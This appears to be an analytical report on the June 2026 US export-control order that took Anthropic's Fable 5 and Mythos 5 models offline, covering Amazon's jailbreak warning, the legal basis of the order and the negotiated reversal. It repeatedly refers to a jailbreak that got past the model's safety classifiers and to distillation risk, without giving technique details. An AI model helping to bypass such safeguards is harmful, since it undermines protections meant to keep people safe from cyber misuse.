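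Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. The US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved everything and was fine-tuning further changes. Anthropic was therefore willing to work on the problem within days, but its best models were offline by then, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate that it had lacked on Friday afternoon.

However, nobody on Anthropic's side has said that the company offered a specific fix, or a date for one, during the calls. If it had, its sources would surely have told reporters, since that was the easiest way to rebut Sacks. Most likely, Amodei neither offered to change Fable 5 nor ruled it out.

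The two sides largely agree that Anthropic disputed the need for a fix. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Politico about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic's statement that night played down the finding, which is consistent with the complaint.

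*The Once and Future Fable 2*, an earlier post in thezvi's series on the affair, also describes Amodei as trying to explain that there was no situation to fix. The post is not hostile to Anthropic, since it says the shutdown was done "deeply stupidly", but it relies on others' reporting rather than direct knowledge of the calls.

Officials could easily have heard "there is nothing to fix" as "we won't fix it", and the bypass stayed open either way. They had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, so it is easy to see why the senior White House official said they were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known vulnerability.

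Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. That charge would be fair if Amodei had believed the jailbreak was dangerous and kept selling the model anyway. If he believed it was harmless, he may have been wrong or too confident, but he was making a technical judgement, and Katie Moussouris reached the same one after reading the report. Nothing reported from the calls suggests that he privately thought the jailbreak was dangerous.

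Bessent may still have been right that it was a bad decision, at least for Anthropic's business. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic would not have needed a licence to end a voluntary pause, though the pause might have lasted just as long, since the same agencies could have rejected the same first fix. And if officials really were asking only about Fable 5, the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software could have kept using it.

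## Whether Jassy's call caused the order

Headlines saying that Jassy "triggered" the crackdown combine three claims: that he spoke to officials before they acted, that there would have been no order on June 12 if he hadn't, and that his warning was the main reason for it. The evidence for the first claim is very good, but the other two are harder to establish because officials already had other complaints about Anthropic.

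Most accounts put Jassy's conversations with the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11, the day before the order. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times story, puts them on Friday. He may have spoken to officials on both days, and even a Friday conversation could have come before the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. that day.

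In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic confirmed that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's document, but did not say that the document caused the order. On June 12, Anthropic had written that it believed the report was the basis of the order, but it was guessing at the government's reasons at the time.

Axios, which had followed the story for three weeks, wrote in its July 3 account of how the models came back that Amazon's warning had triggered the controls. But this was Axios's own summary. The US official it cited said only that the government had run its own tests once the problem became apparent.

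### The dispute over who could use Mythos

Officials had been considering export controls on Anthropic before Jassy spoke to them. The Washington Post reported on June 15 that the trouble began when Anthropic added roughly 50 organisations to the approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which retold the Post's story, added that Anthropic took several days to name the new organisations.

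That delay first led senior officials to consider using export controls "to claw back the technology", according to a passage of the Post's story that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted. When the names arrived, they included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access and the administration held off on the controls, according to a later Post story, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

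Anthropic does not seem to have explained the delay. No known rule required it to clear its customers with the White House, but it had just submitted 111 names for approval and could have guessed that officials would want to see the other 50.

The telecoms company was probably SK Telecom, which David Sacks named on his podcast. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, SK Telecom had announced on June 4 that it had joined Project Glasswing and had early access to Mythos. South Korea's two other big operators denied any involvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos, and KT said an internal review had found no such issues.

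SK Telecom denied the accusation, saying "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China," as quoted by Herrera and Nolan. That denial does not address whether Anthropic removed the company. Officials have not published any evidence for their suspicion, and they described it differently. The Post's sources spoke of suspected ties to China, while the White House told Axios about "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party".

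SK Telecom's announcement also helps to date the dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan on or before June 18 that the request to cut off a telecoms company had come several weeks earlier. But if that company was SK Telecom and it still had access when it made its announcement on June 4, Anthropic cut it off no more than eight days before the order. Officials would then have clearly remembered the episode when Jassy raised the jailbreak.

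Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns The Washington Post. The newspaper disclosed this in its story, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advised readers to keep it in mind. The Post's account, in which Anthropic had already provoked the government, suits Amazon, but the White House told Axios much the same thing. People close to Anthropic also agree that the company removed a telecoms company at the government's request. They deny only that the government had to threaten export controls to get Anthropic to do so.

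Gizmodo took the Post's story to mean that the order was already "locked and loaded" and that Amazon's finding finally prompted officials to issue it. The second claim is more convincing than the first, because if officials had set the controls aside once Anthropic removed the company, they needed a new reason to revive them.

### The suspected China-linked group

A single source told Albergotti that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order. He could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had got access or how the White House had found out. One danger he mentioned was distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities.

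The Post's story two days later suggested that the group was the Korean telecoms company, and Gizmodo adopted that explanation. If so, nobody had broken in; Anthropic had given a customer access and then withdrawn it. By June 12 there would have been no leak for an order to stop, but the episode would have been a reason to distrust Anthropic's judgement.

The other possibility is that a different group got in by theft or a jailbreak, but no one has published evidence of such a group. If officials believed that a Chinese group was using Mythos on June 12, it would be strange not to tell Anthropic, the one company that could cut off the group's access. Anthropic says they did not tell it. Officials might have wanted to protect a secret source.

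Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 letter warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But the powers he was using cover exactly that risk, so he would have had to give a reason of this kind whether or not anyone had already gained access.

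### Whether the order would have come without Amazon

The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government let Anthropic launch the model even though, by June 9, it had a legal tool in mind, a recent grievance, and its most expert agency asking it to act.

The Irish Times also reports, citing people close to the matter, that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days before the release. "Approved" may overstate what happened, but the department evidently saw no reason to stop the model on Tuesday, before it issued the order on Friday.

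It was also already public that someone might get past the safeguards, since Anthropic had disclosed on launch day that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. There is no sign that this disclosure led officials in Washington to consider an order. The known change between Tuesday and Friday was that companies started calling the government.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and it attributed the shutdown to all the calls together. Nobody appears to have named the other companies. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials in response to the warnings.

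The other companies probably called because they had heard about Amazon's finding or had general worries about the model, although Fox Business reported that they had found the jailbreak independently. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that, as far as it understood, only one potential jailbreak had been shared with the government, and Sacks and Trump each described a single source for the warning. The calls also all came within hours of Amazon's, which would be quite a coincidence if six companies had been working separately. If the others had found the jailbreak independently, the government would probably have heard about it that week even if Amazon had kept quiet.

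The order may well have depended on both Amazon's warning and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking claimed that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. That claim is convenient for officials, since it makes Anthropic responsible for the shutdown, but it is also plausible, because officials spent part of Friday pressing Amodei to withdraw the model.

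There would probably have been no order on June 12 if Amazon had said nothing, but it is much less certain that there would never have been one. The NSA would presumably have kept pushing, and Anthropic itself expected people to find more jailbreaks. One of those might have started the same argument in July.

The case that Jassy himself caused the order is a little weaker than the case that Amazon did, because Amazon also sent officials its report. If he had not mentioned the finding, the report might still have reached them, perhaps more slowly and through security staff. But his call got Bessent's attention. According to Mueller, Bessent had spent the months since April steering the administration away from a hands-off approach to AI. Few officials were more likely to take a warning about Fable 5 seriously, or better placed to get other senior people to do so. Cabinet members were discussing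 the model the next morning, and that speed supports Herrera and Nolan's claim that the call "set in motion a chain of events".

### The Pentagon contract fight

Anthropic's critics and defenders had another obvious explanation for the order, that the administration already disliked the company. Over the winter the Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that on February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same day, shortly after a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic to give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government had never before given an American business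 that label, and Anthropic sued.

Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April, according to Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026). But Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government improved that month because it worked with national security agencies on the release of Mythos. According to Axios, the White House led the improvement, and Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles re-engaged the company. Both attended the Friday morning meeting about Fable 5, which makes it less plausible that the order was the Pentagon's revenge. The Irish Times also reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models in June.

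The government's decision to restrict only Anthropic looks more suspicious. The Irish Times wrote that OpenAI had models with comparable abilities, which the order did not restrict. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the paper that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. Officials answered that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That is at least consistent with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model.

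The Pentagon fight probably didn't cause the order, but it very likely influenced it. The official who told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" was describing a reputation the company had before anyone had heard of Fable 5. On Friday afternoon, Amodei was asking people who had been hearing this for months to take his word that a jailbreak was harmless.

### What the June 2 executive order required

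Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed ten days before the controls. The order was part of a broader shift in how the administration treated AI companies. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the administration had mostly left them alone until Mythos, and that the industry had been worried about the shift for weeks.

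In the text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gives nearly all the instructions to federal agencies. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA would decide which models qualified. In the same period, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

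- It could ask the government whether a model it was developing would count as covered.
- It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- It could work with the government to choose those partners.

The framework was due by August 1, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, more than seven weeks earlier, when there was no finished framework for it to follow voluntarily. The order did not bind Anthropic, because Trump specified that nothing in this part of it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It did not protect Anthropic either, because Trump left agencies' powers under other laws untouched.

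A fairer complaint is that Anthropic must have had a good idea of what officials wanted before it released Fable 5. It wrote on June 30 that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic publicly welcomed the order and then released Fable 5 before the review process existed, and thought this had probably added to the administration's frustration. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which was much of what the framework was meant to achieve.

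The part about choosing partners together is closer to the officials' complaint. They were upset that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the Mythos list without consulting them. But Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion on the day Trump signed the order, so it can hardly have been defying the order when it chose those organisations.

Like the Pentagon fight, the executive order doesn't explain the timing of the controls. If the offence was releasing Fable 5 too early, officials knew about it on June 9 but did nothing until Amazon's warning arrived.

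### Whether the jailbreak was the main reason

Duncan wrote that the government had given no official explanation for the controls by June 18, when four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done beforehand. Unnamed officials gave reporters somewhat different reasons. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one said on the day of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Over the following weekend, a US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off.

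Those conditions differ because Anthropic could patch a jailbreak but could not secure the government's computers. Trump's June 2 order had given agencies 30 days, until July 2, to prioritise the defence of those systems, and Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic and the government finished work on the new classifier in the same period, but it is a reason not to assume that the fix alone brought Fable 5 back.

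The scope of the June 12 order also suggests that it wasn't only about the jailbreak. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although nobody with access to Mythos 5 needed a jailbreak. He may have wanted to control the underlying model under both its names. But the dispute over the Mythos list gave officials a reason separate from the jailbreak to restrict who could use Mythos 5.

The way the models returned supports the same conclusion. Once Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique, it could offer Fable 5 to users around the world from July 1. The government first cleared a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The jailbreak alone does not easily explain why foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the general public did for Fable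 5. The most natural reading is that Amazon's warning was the main reason the government acted against Fable 5, while the dispute over foreign access had at least as much to do with the restrictions on Mythos 5.

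## Who took the decision, under what power, and how it was reversed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 12 order, but he did not make the decision alone. According to the US official who spoke to Axios in July, Lutnick phoned Dario Amodei that day at President Trump's direction and warned him that a letter imposing export controls was coming.

The official said only that Trump directed the call. But Lutnick used the call to announce the letter, so Trump almost certainly knew about the letter and approved it. Nobody has reported what his advisers told him about the jailbreak, or whether he understood that a rule about foreigners would also cut off Americans. He stayed involved, refusing a request from the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

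Other departments did not formally review the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Lutnick instead sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need those departments' sign-off, S&P Global reported. Senior officials had discussed Fable 5 that morning, but their hurried meeting was a weaker check than a formal review would have been.

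### A rule about foreigners that withdrew a product

When Amodei called back that evening, Lutnick reportedly confirmed that the goal was to take both models offline. But the letter restricted only foreigners. If the official's account is right, Lutnick used a rule about who may receive American technology to cut off Americans too, which export control law does not let him order directly.

The account comes from one unnamed official, and Lutnick may only have meant that he accepted the consequence. But it fits what an administration official told Axios on the night of the order, that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the models and sent the letter when that failed. Anthropic paused them in response to the letter.

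A more innocent explanation for a worldwide ban is that one covering only hostile countries might have been easy to evade, because a Russian spy can pose as a customer in Ohio or Toronto. That doesn't explain why Lutnick also barred Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

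### What Lutnick wrote on June 12

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main requirement. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could have applied, but no licensing office could vet one by one the hundreds of millions of people to whom the company said it had deployed Fable 5. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply.

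He cited two legal powers:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- A rule in the Export Administration Regulations, the bureau's rulebook, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

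Lutnick gave no technical finding to support either. As Gizmodo noted, he did not mention cybersecurity. He also did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. Bullock (2026) read the letter before it became public and, in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, called it "mostly a bunch of legalese". Officials may have had classified evidence, but Anthropic could not tell from the letter what it would have to fix and had to find out in meetings.

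The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked for the missing evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of their twelve questions was whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, they wrote, the 2018 act requires before it can identify a model as an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't need the usual interagency process. That addresses the second of Lutnick's two powers, but not obviously the first, which the members were asking about.

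### Whether using a model counts as an export

Most of the legal criticism is based on the distinction between using a model and receiving it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

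The government's earlier opinions and rules support the critics. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued advisory opinions that companies took to mean that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau added in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

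The House of Representatives also seems to have thought the government lacked this power. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill doesn't prove this, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

Critics also objected to the order's breadth. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it against the citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls a worldwide ban by the same method unprecedented. The regulations also exempt software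 that is already widely available, which gave Anthropic a plausible way out, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. If he was right, Anthropic switched off a product that the order never covered. But a company facing criminal penalties would be foolish to rely on that reading, especially when the Commerce Secretary had reportedly told its chief executive that he wanted the models offline.

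### The best defence of the order

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought the government had a plausible legal framework this time, unlike when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as, in his example, software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building that software, the instructions themselves might be a controlled export, even though the model never left its server.

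On this theory, a total ban is a precaution. Anthropic could not guarantee that its classifiers would stop every such answer, so the only way to prevent an illegal export was to keep all foreigners out. The theory matches what officials were worried about, but Lutnick didn't use it. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, he restricted the models themselves, and named neither the dangerous outputs nor the controlled items they would help to build. The theory also makes the legality of a blanket ban depend on how well the safeguards worked, which was the point in dispute.

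The department might also argue that using a model is nearly as good as having a copy, because a rival can train its own system on the model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, and the bureau doesn't consider it an export to give that version to a foreigner inside the United States.

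Export lawyers who sympathise with the government appeal to the law's broader purpose. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* acknowledges that the bureau has controlled encryption tools for decades. Even Mayer Brown, which called the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

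This is a good answer to the claim that software can't be exported, but the critics' complaint is that nobody received the software. The government had a fair claim to control some of what Fable 5 could produce, but a much weaker one to treat every foreigner's conversation with the model as an export.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose software team includes Canadians working in Canada, challenged the order in court on June 23. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic, which had sued over the Pentagon's label, was not a party to this case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It presumably expected to get its models back faster by negotiating. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate harm and much of the reason for a court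 to rule.

### How the models came back

The government imposed the controls without a formal interagency review, but many agencies took part in the talks about lifting them. On Monday, June 15, senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also attended. The White House science office, Treasury chief information officer Sam Corcos and the National Security Agency (NSA) joined the technical discussions too. One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

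The US official said various agency heads "gradually" approved Anthropic's changes, after government testers had sent the company back to do more work. The official did not name the agency heads or say whether any of them could have blocked the release. Lutnick signed the letters, but it isn't clear that he could have lifted the controls if an agency such as the NSA had objected.

Anthropic also changed who negotiated for it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. A source told Axios, however, that Amodei never stepped aside for anyone. Lutnick had addressed the June 12 letter to Amodei but sent the next two to Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, which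 supports the first account. Brown's technical knowledge may have mattered as much as Amodei's manner, because Brown could discuss the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists.

In his letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported, and he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

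The version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted classifiers to restrain the general public. Anthropic had also handled Mythos this way in April.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

### Anthropic's commitments

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick identified in the June 30 letter:

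- Anthropic will look for security risks and address them proactively.
- It will work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its current and future models.
- It will inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", so the three commitments are conditions in practice. *The Weekly Inference*, from Steptoe, another law firm, also says that "the return has conditions". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to the commitments.

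Anthropic promised to "scale up" its collaboration with the government by giving officials access to models and safeguards before release, warning them quickly about jailbreaks, and providing computing power for joint research. These promises look voluntary, since Lutnick did not list them separately. But the phrase "protocols and standards" is vague enough that officials could later treat early access as part of the deal.

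The promises were probably a small burden on Anthropic in the short run, because it already had an arrangement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test its models before release. But Lutnick can now respond to a broken promise by restricting the models again. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms are also secret, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping them.

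### Whether other developers faced the same rule

Officials gave reporters different answers about whether the controls would apply to other AI companies. The Information reported that the government was unlikely to extend them, in a story listed alongside its *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. An official said the directive was specific to how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. But an official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

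The two statements are compatible if the first was about export controls and the second about government review. On that reading, every developer of a powerful enough model has to show it to officials, and Anthropic got the letter because it resisted when officials raised a problem. The order would then be as much a penalty for not cooperating as a judgement that the product was dangerous. However, Lutnick's legal grounds concerned only the technology and who might get it.

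OpenAI was the first competitor affected. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners approved by the government. It planned a wider release in the following weeks. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". There is no sign that OpenAI received an export control letter, but it took the request seriously without one because it had seen Anthropic lose two models overnight.

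Ten days earlier, Kahn (2026) had argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a mandatory licensing system for frontier AI but would not admit it. He quoted Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, as saying the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly complains that the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance Trump had disclaimed in his executive order ten days before it.

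OpenAI's case supports them in part. Showing a model to officials and then releasing it in stages is close to what Trump's voluntary framework describes, and a company could reasonably agree to it. But when Rep. Ami Bera asked in July whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pointed to the bureau's power to limit a model's spread, which makes the framework hard to call voluntary.

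### No new law by December

Days before the June 12 letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, but that there should be safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein, who quoted the essay, thought Congress would have to write standards and a process if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

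Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle part of the argument about exports, was still pending at the end of June. Two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had proposed compulsory independent audits of frontier developers in June, in their draft Great American AI Act, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.
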